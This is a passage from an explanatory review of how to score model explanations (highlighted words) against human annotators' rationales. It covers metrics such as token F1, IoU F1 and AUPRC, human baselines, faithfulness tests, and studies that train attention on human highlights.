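The model's output is the same in every row, but its token F1 ranges from 0.67 to 0.86 and its IoU F1 from 0 to 0.80. The union gives the highest token F1 but the second-lowest IoU F1. B's three neighbouring words form one span, and "clumsy" and "awful" each cover only a third of it, so neither counts as a match. If the program treated the comma after "dialogue" as a separate, unmarked word, B's highlight would have two spans and the IoU F1 would rise to 0.40.

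Papers also use the name "IoU F1" for different calculations. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) keeps the 0.5 threshold. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) has no threshold and averages each span's best overlap. Muscato and colleagues describe a threshold in their main text, but their appendix gives the formula 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which for a single text is token F1. Against the union, the example highlight scores 0.40 with the threshold, 0.61 with the averaged overlaps and 0.86 with the appendix formula. The appendix formula can't have produced Muscato and colleagues' results, because their IoU F1 and token F1 scores differ widely.

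Token F1 and IoU F1 also require deciding how many words the model's highlight should include. One option in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* is to take as many top-scoring words as the reference contains. The example model would then highlight four words when scored against the union and two when scored against C. Its token F1 would rise from 0.86 to 1.00 for the union and fall from 0.80 to 0.50 for C. AUPRC avoids this decision, but it does not measure whether the model would have highlighted too much or too little.

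Uninformative highlights can also score well. Marking all six words gives a token F1 of 0.80 against the union, close to the example model's 0.86, but only 0.50 against the majority. DeYoung and colleagues report that random word scores have an AUPRC of 0.014 on full-length articles about clinical trials, where a model's attention weights reach 0.506. On short common-sense questions, random scores reach 0.594, attention reaches only 0.606, and two other explanation methods do worse than random. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore strong on the clinical trial articles but below chance on the common-sense questions.

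F1 weights precision and recall equally, which isn't always appropriate. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest emphasizing recall if a model marks all the evidence but the annotators marked only some of it, and precision in the opposite case. However, a model can maximize recall by highlighting everything, so recall alone is useful only if the length of the model's highlights is limited.

### What a person would score

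Researchers often put a model's score in context by reporting how well people do on the same measure. This figure is called the human ceiling, on the assumption that a model can't be expected to match people better than they match each other. The two common ways to calculate it can give very different results.

| Highlight | Mean token F1 against the majority | Mean token F1 against individual annotators |
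|---|---|---|
| Example model | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Annotators A, B and C | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Every word marked | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The annotators average 0.77 against the majority vote, partly because each of them helped decide it, but only 0.57 against each other. The model scores 0.80 against the majority. Comparing that score with the annotators' 0.77 is unfair to the model, which had no vote, while comparing it with their 0.57 is unfair to the annotators, because the majority is a more stable reference than another annotator.

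A fair comparison scores the model and the annotators against the same references and never scores annotators against their own highlights. With three annotators, the simplest method is to use each annotator's highlights as a separate reference, which gives 0.76 for the model and 0.57 for the annotators. With a larger panel, researchers can leave out one annotator at a time, merge the others' highlights, and score both the model and the omitted annotator against the merged highlights.

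ERASER's film reviews show how much the choice of reference can matter. Each review had two annotators, and DeYoung and colleagues report a human F1 of 0.80 against the majority vote, with an average precision of 0.69 and an average recall of 0.99. We would expect near-perfect recall if the reference kept only the words that both people marked, since each person's highlights would then contain the whole reference. In that case, the two annotators' F1 with each other would be only about 0.69. The best of the four models that selected words or sentences reached 0.32, so people would still be well ahead, but by less than the published figures suggest.

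People's agreement with each other isn't a true ceiling on a model's score either. A model that finds the words most people mark can agree with each annotator better than the annotators agree among themselves, as the example model does. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge rated 168 images. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person but 0.73 with their majority, which was higher than the kappa between any two people. The majority didn't include the judge's ratings, so they can't explain the higher kappa. Voting probably raised it by removing some individual quirks. The judge's scores with individuals are a fairer comparison, and they were within the human range and above the human average.

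*AltRA-Test* (2026) makes this comparison more formal. It repeatedly samples items with three human annotations each, replaces one person's annotation with a model's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls. In the six-word review, replacing A, B or C with the example model would raise the average pairwise F1 from 0.57 to 0.62, 0.70 or 0.76. An older method, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), estimates how likely a model is to do at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator.

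Researchers should also measure human agreement on the same texts they use to score the model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the labels of 13 language models with those of one human annotator at a time, and that annotator had no part in deciding which texts were ambiguous. In the studies with more reliable human labels, average agreement was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. If researchers measured human agreement on the clear texts and the models' agreement on the ambiguous ones, the models would look much worse than people even if both found the same texts difficult.

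Even a fair comparison with people needs a simple baseline. In the table above, marking every word scores 0.56 against individual annotators, almost the same as the annotators' 0.57. On a text this short, token F1 hardly distinguishes a typical person's choices from marking every word.

### Seven instructions and five explanation methods

In a third experiment, Chiang and Lee tested how much the reference matters while keeping the model fixed. They trained BERT on film reviews and on common-sense questions, then scored five explanation methods against the highlights workers made under each of the seven instructions.

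Three of the methods measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in each word's numerical representation. Gradient does this directly, Smooth Gradient averages over several slightly altered copies of the text, and Integrated Gradient adds up the sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one. Occlusion hides one word at a time and records how much the model's score for the correct answer changes. LIME deletes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the results.

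For each text, Chiang and Lee took the n highest-scoring words, where n was the average number of words the three annotators had marked, rounded down. They then calculated kappa between these words and the words each annotator had marked, and kept the highest of the three values.

| Method | Film reviews, removal test | Film reviews, examples with marked phrases | Film reviews, range over all seven instructions | Common-sense questions, range over all seven |
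|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.55–0.61 |
| Smooth Gradient | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40–0.43 | 0.55–0.61 |
| Integrated Gradient | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.34–0.47 | 0.29–0.36 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.26–0.34 | 0.29–0.32 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.18–0.25 |

On the film reviews, Integrated Gradient scores best when the reference comes from annotators who marked words whose removal would make them less confident. When the annotators instead followed examples that marked whole phrases, it scores clearly below Gradient and Smooth Gradient, whose scores hardly change between the two references. Two papers that each used only one of these references could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

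Chiang and Lee expected Occlusion to score highest with the removal test, because both depend on what happens when a word is removed. It did, but it scored equally high when annotators marked "parts" that "support" the label, and LIME and Integrated Gradient also scored highest with the removal test. The similarity between Occlusion and the removal test may therefore explain little of the result. The length of the highlights may also have affected the scores. Annotators marked 21% of the words under the removal test and 45% after seeing marked phrases, so the explanation methods also had to choose fewer words under the removal test. A method that ranks a few words well and the rest badly would score better with shorter highlights.

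The pattern didn't hold for the common-sense questions, where Integrated Gradient and LIME scored lower with the removal test than with most other instructions. Gradient and Smooth Gradient had by far the highest scores under every instruction. BERT answered only 48.5% of these questions correctly, and Chiang and Lee suggest that the explanation methods may not work well on such a weak model.

Keeping only the best of the three kappas raises all the scores. In the six-word review, the annotators marked 2.33 words on average, so the example model would highlight two, "awful" and "clumsy". A highlighted the same two words, so the model would score 1.00, although its average kappa with the three annotators is only 0.64. Taking the best match makes sense if matching any one person's explanation is enough, but the score also rises with the number of annotators, because there are more highlights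 to match.

### Hard and soft references for hate speech

The merging rule can decide which of two models looks better. In an example from Muscato and colleagues' study, three annotators marked words in a hostile post about immigration. A model trained on hard references highlighted six words, exactly those that at least two annotators had marked. A model trained on soft references highlighted nine, exactly those that anyone had marked. The first model therefore has a token F1 of 1.00 against the majority vote and 0.80 against the set of all marked words, while the second has the reverse. Muscato and colleagues say the longer highlight captures more of the annotators' diversity. It does for this post, but it would score lower on a benchmark based on majority votes.

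The main experiment varied the references used for training. It included hard references with majority labels, soft references with soft labels, and three "intermediate" versions, which combined majority labels with the union of the highlights, a random selection of words, or the whole text. The data came from HateXplain and HateBRXplain, and the models were English and Portuguese versions of BERT.

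Muscato and colleagues used two existing training methods. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) first teaches a model to fill in hidden parts of the human highlight, then trains it on the labels. Supervised rational attention (SRA), from Eilertsen and colleagues, trains the model's attention towards the marked words. The table shows the plausibility scores of the main versions. For each method and dataset, it includes two soft versions with different loss functions, the formulas that measure the model's error during training.

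| Method | Training reference | HateXplain: IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | HateBRXplain: IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP | Hard | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.447 | 0.552 | 0.607 |
| MRP | Union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 | 0.356 | 0.479 | 0.502 |
| MRP | Soft, better version | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.578 |
| MRP | Soft, weaker version | 0.301 | 0.373 | 0.316 | 0.347 | 0.466 | 0.526 |
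| SRA | Hard | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| SRA | Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| SRA | Random words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| SRA | Soft, better version | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| SRA | Soft, weaker version | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that models generally score better with softer references, on both hard and soft measures. The HateXplain results partly support this. The better soft version of SRA has the highest token F1 and AUPRC of all, and soft references also raised MRP's token F1 and IoU F1. But they lowered its AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.435, although AUPRC is the measure meant for graded scores.

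On HateBRXplain, the conclusion doesn't hold for plausibility. SRA trained on hard references scores best on all three measures, and by a wide margin on IoU F1. This is possibly because the dataset has only two annotators per comment, who agreed fairly well, so a soft reference adds little information.

On HateXplain, the choice of loss function affected SRA's token F1 more than the choice between hard and soft references. The two soft versions differ by 0.207, while the better one beats the hard version by 0.030. Since the hard and soft versions also use different loss functions, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference between them comes from the references.

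On HateXplain, the model trained on randomly selected words has the highest IoU F1, 0.557. If those words came from the annotators' marks, this reference is just a shortened union of the marks. If they came from the whole post, it is hard to see why training on them should help a model match human explanations, and the result would be a reason to distrust IoU F1.

Soft labels brought SRA's predictions closer to the annotators' votes on both HateXplain and HateBRXplain, but moved MRP's predictions further away. Conventional accuracy changed noticeably only for MRP on HateBRXplain, where it fell from 0.902 to 0.714 in one soft version and rose to 0.918 in another that used a different loss function. In Muscato and colleagues' faithfulness tests, SRA generally did better on the hard measures and MRP on the soft ones.

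### Do hard and soft measures agree?

If hard and soft measures ranked models in the same order, a paper's choice between them would matter less. Muscato and colleagues calculated correlations across the trained versions, about ten per dataset.

| Pair of measures | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| IoU F1 and token F1 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Token F1 and AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| IoU F1 and AUPRC | 0.01 | 0.35 |
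| Accuracy and soft accuracy | −0.28 | 0.51 |

The two hard plausibility measures mostly agree, but on HateXplain, models' IoU F1 and AUPRC scores showed almost no correlation. These estimates are very uncertain because there are only ten models. An observed correlation of 0.01 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6.

Muscato and colleagues also tested whether the hard measures differed significantly from their soft counterparts. None of the six pairs differed significantly on HateXplain, while four of the six did on HateBRXplain. The researchers suggest that higher annotator agreement in the Portuguese data reduces noise.

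The HateXplain result doesn't prove that hard and soft evaluation are equivalent. With about ten models, only large differences can reach significance, and the average gap between IoU F1 and AUPRC was about 0.2. The tests also compare the values of measures with different scales. AUPRC could be 0.2 higher than IoU F1 for every model, and the two measures would still rank the models identically. The tests therefore don't show whether soft references produce better explanations or whether the choice of measure changes which model scores best.

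To see how automatic scores relate to human judgment, Muscato and colleagues showed five people of different ages, genders and nationalities a soft SRA model's label and highlight for each of 40 HateXplain posts. The posts included both correct and incorrect labels and highlights. The raters scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness and complexity.

The raters often disagreed. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two gave the highlight a 4 for plausibility and the others gave 3, 2 and 1. They agreed much more closely on a post that used explicit slurs against Muslims, where four gave a 4 and one gave a 3, even though the highlight included words such as "if", "do" and "who". So asking people to rate explanations doesn't remove the problem of choosing a reference, because the ratings still depend on whom researchers ask. The raters saw no highlights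 from a model trained on hard references, so the study can't show which kind of highlights people prefer.

### Language models that quote their reasons

Muscato and colleagues trained their models on human highlights, whereas Brandl and Eberle used four language models without training them for the task. These were Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, all fairly small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the range of the models' average kappas with the human reference.

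| Texts | Human reference | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| English film reviews | Two sets, with about eight and two annotators per sentence | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Danish and Italian translations | Two annotators per language | Mostly 0.4–0.6, lowest 0.31 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | Usually one annotator | 0.12–0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | Usually one annotator | 0.19–0.27 |
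| Forced labour: excessive overtime | Usually one annotator | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | Usually one annotator | 0.27–0.41 |
| Climate claims | Three annotators | 0.12–0.24 |

Brandl and Eberle attribute the differences to text length and the difficulty of the task. The film-review sentences average 21 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the news articles about forced labour average 945. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the scores also vary between the four kinds of forced labour in the same collection of articles. Overtime and violence have telltale words such as "hours" and "sexual". For abuse of vulnerability, people and models mostly marked words such as "workers" and "labour", which are common throughout the collection and therefore hard to choose between.

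The references differ as well. For the larger set of English reviews, annotators chose their own labels, and Brandl and Eberle merged the highlights of those who chose correctly. For the other set and its translations, annotators already knew the label. Most of the forced-labour articles have only one annotator, so a model that misses the phrases that person highlighted scores lower, even if a second annotator would have agreed with the model. We can't tell from the kappas how much of the gap between the film reviews and the forced-labour articles comes from the models and how much from the references.

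Comparing models is further complicated because Brandl and Eberle scored explanations only when the model had classified the text correctly, so each model's score covers a different set of texts. They were surprised that Gemma matched human highlights relatively well on the forced-labour articles although it was poor at classifying them. For abuse of vulnerability, Gemma's F1 for the labels was 0.25, compared with Mistral's 0.57. A model that classifies only the obvious cases correctly may well have easier explanations to give. Scoring all four models on the texts they all classified correctly would remove this difference, but it would leave fewer texts.

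*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, on 500 short moral scenarios, each also judged by three human annotators. For some scenarios, people and models gave their reasons by choosing from ten principles, such as harm, justice or keeping promises. Researchers can compare these choices using IoU, just as they compare highlights.

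| Comparison | IoU of principles, everyday morality | IoU of principles, duties and excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Between human annotators | 0.420 | 0.265 |
| Between people and models | 0.350 | 0.235 |
| Between the three large models | 0.687 | 0.478 |

The three large models matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of the scenarios. Machidon and colleagues conclude that models can agree with people's judgments while giving different moral reasons. But people also agreed with each other much more on labels than on reasons, and the models' reasons differed from people's only somewhat more than people's reasons differed from each other. The figures comparing people with models also include four smaller open models, so the large models may have done better or worse than the average.

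The models' reasons were much more alike than people's. If one of these models replaced several human annotators, the reference would probably look more reliable. Other models of the same kind would probably also match it more easily, without being any closer to human reasoning.

### What a paper needs to report

A plausibility score is only interpretable if readers know what the model was compared with and what a good score would be. A paper should therefore state:

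- who the annotators were, whether they chose the label themselves, and whether the instructions asked for enough evidence or all of it
- how many people highlighted each text and how the researchers merged their marks, including ties and empty highlights
- which texts the score covers, and whether it leaves out wrong predictions or texts without a majority label
- the exact formula, including whether it compares words or spans, any threshold, and how it averages over texts
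- how the researchers turned influence scores into a highlight, and in particular whether they used the length of the human one
- the scores of people and of simple baselines on the same texts and against the same references
- how much the score varies between training runs or samples of texts

The annotators' expertise belongs in the first item because it affects what they find convincing. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms that may persuade a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is wrong. They also argue that subjective tasks need several valid references instead of one. Publishing every annotator's highlights makes this possible, because other researchers can then recalculate the score with a different merging rule.

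For the invented model, reporting only "token F1 0.80" would be accurate but nearly useless. A more informative report would specify that the model scored 0.80 against the majority vote of three annotators who had marked enough evidence to justify the label. It would also include the model's average score against the individual annotators (0.76), the annotators' average score against each other (0.57), and the score for marking every word (0.56).

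## Whether human reasons can be the ground truth for a model's reasons

A high plausibility score shows only that a model's explanation resembles what people marked. Better annotation can't establish that the model reached its answer for the same reasons, because annotators never observe how the model produces its answer.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Agreement between annotators is evidence that their highlights are reliable. Whether the highlights are valid depends on their use, since they can be a valid measure of what readers find convincing but not of how a classifier works.

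Suppose again that a classifier labels "Clumsy dialogue, awful and far overlong" as negative only because of the word "dialogue". If annotators A, B and C had all marked only "clumsy" and "awful", their alpha would be 1, but the reference would contain nothing that the classifier used. B actually marked "dialogue" too, but the majority vote removes it, so the reference still doesn't overlap with the classifier's reason.

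Low agreement doesn't make every rationale wrong, either. A and C have an IoU of only 0.33, yet each gave good reasons for the label. What low agreement does is limit how closely any explanation can match the annotators. A standard formula from psychological testing shows by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Here the observed correlation is between a model's word scores and the number of annotators who marked each word. The true correlation is the one an unlimited panel would give, and reliability is the correlation between the counts of two similar panels. The formula assumes that panels differ only by chance. In Sullivan and colleagues' study of ten film reviews, reliability was about 0.6 for panels of three, so a model that matched the average reader perfectly would have an observed correlation of only 0.77. A larger panel would raise this figure, but the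 correlation would still measure how well the model matches readers.

### Evidence, mechanisms and procedures

Tan, who argues that highlights alone don't explain a label, divides the human explanations in language datasets into three types:

- A proximal mechanism describes how the text leads to the label. In the example about the album *No Way Out* and its release in 1997, it would supply the missing link between "It" and the album. Such explanations are always partial. This one doesn't explain that 1997 is a year.
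- Evidence is the part of the text that supports the label. Highlights are of this type.
- A procedure is a rule that someone can follow. To decide whether two people are married, for example, one can check whether the words "and his wife" stand between their names.

Highlights also leave out how a model uses the highlighted words. Suppose two classifiers both rely on "clumsy" and "awful" to label the six-word review. One adds up a fixed weight for each word, and the other takes neighbouring words into account. The mask 101000 is correct for both, so even a perfectly faithful highlight would not distinguish them, although only the first must treat "awful" as a bad sign in "not awful".

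Written explanations can describe a mechanism but often don't. Tan quotes an e-SNLI example in which the first sentence describes men in green hats apparently attending a gay pride festival, and the second says men are attending a festival. To explain the label, the annotator wrote that the men are attending the festival, which only repeats the conclusion.

Procedures are easier to test because a programmer can turn them into code and run them, but psychologists don't count them as explanations. Tan cites Keil's remark that knowing how to operate a cash machine doesn't require understanding how it works.

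### Whether people know their own reasons

Human highlights may not even accurately reflect the annotators' own reasons. Tan cites several psychological studies to support this. Wilson and Keil (1998) argue that explaining takes deeper understanding than predicting. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why. An annotator may likewise recognize the right label without being able to explain why it is right.

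Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. Norton and others (2006) studied admissions decisions and found that people can use legitimate information to justify preferences that rest on illegitimate factors such as race. Research on implicit bias suggests that people are often unaware of such influences and so can't report them.

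These studies don't show how often annotators misreport their reasons for labelling a text. We have little reason to doubt someone who marks "awful" in a negative review. Explanations of hate speech labels are easier to get wrong, because an annotator might react to a post's dialect and then mark a rude word in it. Tan also points out that people can produce explanations for incorrect labels.

It therefore seems safer to treat a rationale as an argument for the label than as a record of how the annotator chose it. When researchers supply the label, the rationale can only be an argument, since the annotator didn't choose the label.

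For some tasks, people don't know the reasons. In their 2024 survey, Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of working out who wrote an anonymous text. Programs do this well by counting function words and short strings of letters, which few readers would think of highlighting. An explanation of such a program that readers found plausible would therefore probably not be faithful.

### Testing highlights on a model

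To find out which words a model relies on, researchers can change the text and see how the prediction changes. DeYoung and colleagues adopted two such tests for ERASER:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(highlighted words only)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the label it predicted for the whole text. If the highlight contains the words the model relied on, deleting them should lower p a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only the highlighted words should barely change p, so *low* sufficiency is good. Instructions to annotators use the same two terms, but for a reader's judgment of whether the highlight is complete or enough.

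The table applies both tests to the words A highlighted, "clumsy" and "awful". The first invented classifier relies mainly on critical words, and the second on "dialogue".

| | Relies on critical words | Relies on "dialogue" |
|---|---|---|
| p, whole review | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| p, without "clumsy" and "awful" | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| p, only "clumsy" and "awful" | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| p, empty text | 0.60 | 0.60 |
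| Comprehensiveness | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Sufficiency | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The highlight and the predicted label are the same in both columns, but the highlight explains one classifier's prediction fairly well and the other's badly. This difference can't be calculated from the annotators' marks.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement or human labels to evaluate faithfulness, because an explanation method has to work for wrong predictions too. Both formulas are consistent with this advice because they use the label the model predicted, whether or not it is correct.

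### Why human highlights did poorly

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied these tests to the human highlights in six datasets. It used four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT and the most accurate of the four. It subtracted the sufficiency difference from 1, so a high score is good on both tests.

The human highlights often scored badly. With RoBERTa, average comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. Sufficiency was lower with RoBERTa than with the simpler models in five of the six datasets, so the same highlights looked worse when the model was better. Four of the paper's examples show different causes:

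| Text | Human highlight | Sufficiency (high is good) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about an album's release date, with an encyclopedia passage | Leaves out the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| A comment with two personal attacks | Marks only one of them | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| A man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the next | Marks those two words | 0.002 | 0.999 |
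| A friendly comment without any attack | Marks nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 |

In the first two examples, the annotators left out evidence. The contradiction is highlighted well, but the model hasn't learned that a person can't sit and lie down at the same time. For the friendly comment, an empty highlight looks almost perfectly sufficient because the model predicts "no attack" even when it gets no text.

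Carton and colleagues correct for such default predictions by comparing each change with the effect of deleting the whole text. If no score goes out of range, their formulas reduce to:

normalized sufficiency = (p(highlight only) − p(empty)) / (p(whole) − p(empty))

normalized comprehensiveness = (p(whole) − p(without highlight)) / (p(whole) − p(empty))

These come to 0.30/0.35 = 0.86 and 0.25/0.35 = 0.71 for the classifier that relies on critical words, but only 0.06 and 0.03 for the one that relies on "dialogue". In the personal-attack data, this correction greatly lowered the sufficiency of the mostly empty highlights for harmless comments.

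The tests also give the model unusual input. A classifier trained on full sentences may behave unpredictably on two isolated words, whether or not they were important in the sentence. Carton and colleagues therefore also trained RoBERTa on the highlighted words alone. This improved its accuracy on highlighted words in four of the six datasets. In four datasets, RoBERTa was also more accurate on highlights than on full texts, with or without this training.

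By this measure, human highlights contain a lot of useful information, but the comparison overstates their value because they give the classifier help it would not have in use. Annotators who mark only evidence for the correct label remove the evidence against it, and even the amount they mark can reveal the label. In e-SNLI, they highlighted nearly 40% of the words when the label was "implies" and 16% when it was "neither".

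Carton and colleagues then removed words from the highlights at random. In film reviews and comments with personal attacks, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell quickly. This suggests that the highlights contained several words that could each support the prediction, so leaving one of them in the rest of the text was enough for the model to keep its answer. Annotators who stop once they have highlighted enough evidence will therefore tend to score badly on comprehensiveness.

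The scores also kept changing during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had levelled off. The human highlights were the same throughout, so the changes came entirely from the model. A low score therefore shows a mismatch between the highlights and one model at one stage of training, which doesn't prove that the annotators were wrong.

### Training models to attend to the same words

If a model's reasons differ from human reasons, researchers can try to bring them closer to the human ones by training the model's attention on human highlights. *HateXplain* tested this with BERT, and Eilertsen and colleagues later tried a different method on the same data. The table also includes results for the explanation method LIME.

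| Training of BERT | Words chosen by | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Attention | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Labels and highlights, *HateXplain* | Attention | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Labels only | LIME | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| Labels and highlights, *HateXplain* | LIME | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
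| Labels and highlights, Eilertsen and colleagues | Attention | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

In *HateXplain*, training on highlights worsened the sufficiency of BERT's attention from 0.057 to 0.160 and also made the attention match the annotators less closely. The experiment therefore can't show whether making a model's attention more human makes it less faithful.

The LIME rows show that the loss of sufficiency is specific to attention. For the same trained model, the words LIME selects have a sufficiency of 0.004, so a few words were enough for BERT to keep its prediction, but they weren't the ones with the highest attention.

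Eilertsen and colleagues brought attention much closer to the human marks, raising IoU F1 from 0.120 to 0.539. Comprehensiveness stayed about the same, at 0.417 compared with 0.424, a difference well within the variation between their training runs. Deleting the chosen words therefore lowered the model's confidence no more than before. Sufficiency improved to −0.013. The negative value means the model was slightly more confident when it saw only the highlighted words.

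These results show that the attention now points to words that people consider important and that are enough for the model's prediction, but BERT may have relied on the same slurs and insults before the training. To find out whether the training changed which words the model relies on, researchers could apply the two tests to the same human-marked words in models with and without it.

The model's reasoning may not have changed much. The training acted directly on only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, the parallel components that compute attention, and the other heads can pass on information from any word. When Eilertsen and colleagues increased the strength of the training from zero to its maximum, IoU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while the F1 for labels stayed nearly constant. The trained head could have learned to mark words as humans do while the rest of the network classified posts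 much as before.

One example is a post that compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Annotators labelled it hate speech, and after training, the model's attention focused on the words they had marked. Training also raised the probability of "hate speech" from 7% to 39%, but the model still chose "offensive". The words it highlighted therefore look like a good explanation for "hate speech", even though the model didn't choose that label.

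On the Portuguese comments in HateBRXplain, the same method scored 0.745 on token F1 but only 0.454 on comprehensiveness. With another version of the same Portuguese BERT, the words LIME picked scored lower on token F1 (0.670) but higher on comprehensiveness (0.909). The two versions were trained differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, removing the highlights that were closer to the human ones affected the model's predictions less.

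### Checking with other explanation methods

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) directly tested whether such training changes what a model relies on in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained a language model to classify film-review sentences while pushing the output of one explanation method closer to the human highlights. They then examined the model with other explanation methods not used in the training. If the model had come to rely more on the highlighted words, these methods should also show it.

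AUC measures the match as the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen highlighted word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 50 is chance level and 100 is perfect. Rollout combines attention from all the network's layers, and DecompX traces each word's contribution through them. All figures are averages over 15 training runs.

| Training | AUC, top-layer attention | AUC, rollout | AUC, DecompX | F1 for labels |
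|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 94.4 |
| Labels, with top-layer attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 94.3 |
| Labels, with rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 |
| Labels, with rollout forced to match | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 |

Guiding the top layer more than doubled its match with the human highlights but left the match for rollout and DecompX almost unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model met the training target in its top layer while other layers kept using the unmarked words. In the last row, they required rollout to match the highlights almost as closely as possible. All the methods then showed the model relying more on the highlighted words, but the model became less accurate.

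The loss of accuracy doesn't prove that human reasons are bad. The highlights came from a rule applied to people's ratings of every phrase, so they may have left out useful context. Forcing a model to follow them this closely may also be too strict. But the results show that a better match in one layer is weak evidence of a change in the whole model.

Guiding the top layer also raised the average F1 on longer film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, mainly because fewer training runs produced very poor models. This gain may not come from learning human reasons. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and a newer model, DeBERTa, on either human highlights or the same number of random words, chosen where possible from those humans had not marked. The random words often helped about as much.

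Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the extra training target works as noise and keeps a model from memorizing its training data. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so that a model could learn them only by memorizing. Models trained on labels alone began to memorize them, while both kinds of attention training limited this. The researchers also explained the models' predictions with SHAP, another method that estimates each word's contribution. Models whose attention matched the human highlights more closely did not have SHAP results that matched the highlights more closely.

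### Finding words that should not matter

Human highlights did have a clear advantage when the training data contained a misleading clue. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in up to three quarters of 500 film reviews. They replaced all full stops and question marks with exclamation marks in positive reviews, and all full stops and exclamation marks with question marks in negative ones. A model could then learn to classify most of the reviews by punctuation alone.

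The table shows F1 scores when three quarters of the training reviews had the clue, with one training formula for each model. In the reversed test reviews, negative reviews had exclamation marks and positive reviews had question marks.

| Model | Attention trained on | Normal punctuation | Reversed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Nothing | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| BERT | Random words | 0.57 | 0.00 |
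| BERT | Human highlights | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa | Nothing | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa | Random words | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa | Human highlights | 0.94 | 0.37 |

With human highlights, BERT became much better at classifying normal reviews, so it must have learned more from the words. But it still got nearly every reversed review wrong, so punctuation still overrode the words when the two conflicted. The benefit also depended on the training formula. With a different formula, BERT scored 0.76 on normal reviews with human highlights and 0.77 with random words highlighted instead.

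Human highlights can also help people notice such problems in a finished model. If an explanation gives most of the weight to question marks, which no annotator highlighted, something is probably wrong. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the model or the explanation is at fault, but researchers can find out by changing the punctuation and checking whether the predictions change.

The best argument for keeping human reasons as a standard is that they can define what a good reason would be, even if they don't describe the reasons a model has. For example, a moderation service may require its classifier to remove posts for insults or threats and not for naming a religious group. Annotators can identify the acceptable reasons, and a model that relies on other reasons fails the requirement even when its labels are correct. But researchers must first establish what the model relies on. Otherwise,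 a model could pass by producing acceptable explanations for decisions it made on other grounds.

### A baseline for readers

Human highlights can also show how useful an explanation could be to readers. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, used them this way to evaluate a system called FRESH. The system works in three steps:

1. A first classifier reads the whole text and gives each word an importance score.
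2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words or passage and discards the rest.
3. A second classifier, trained only on such extracts, predicts the label.

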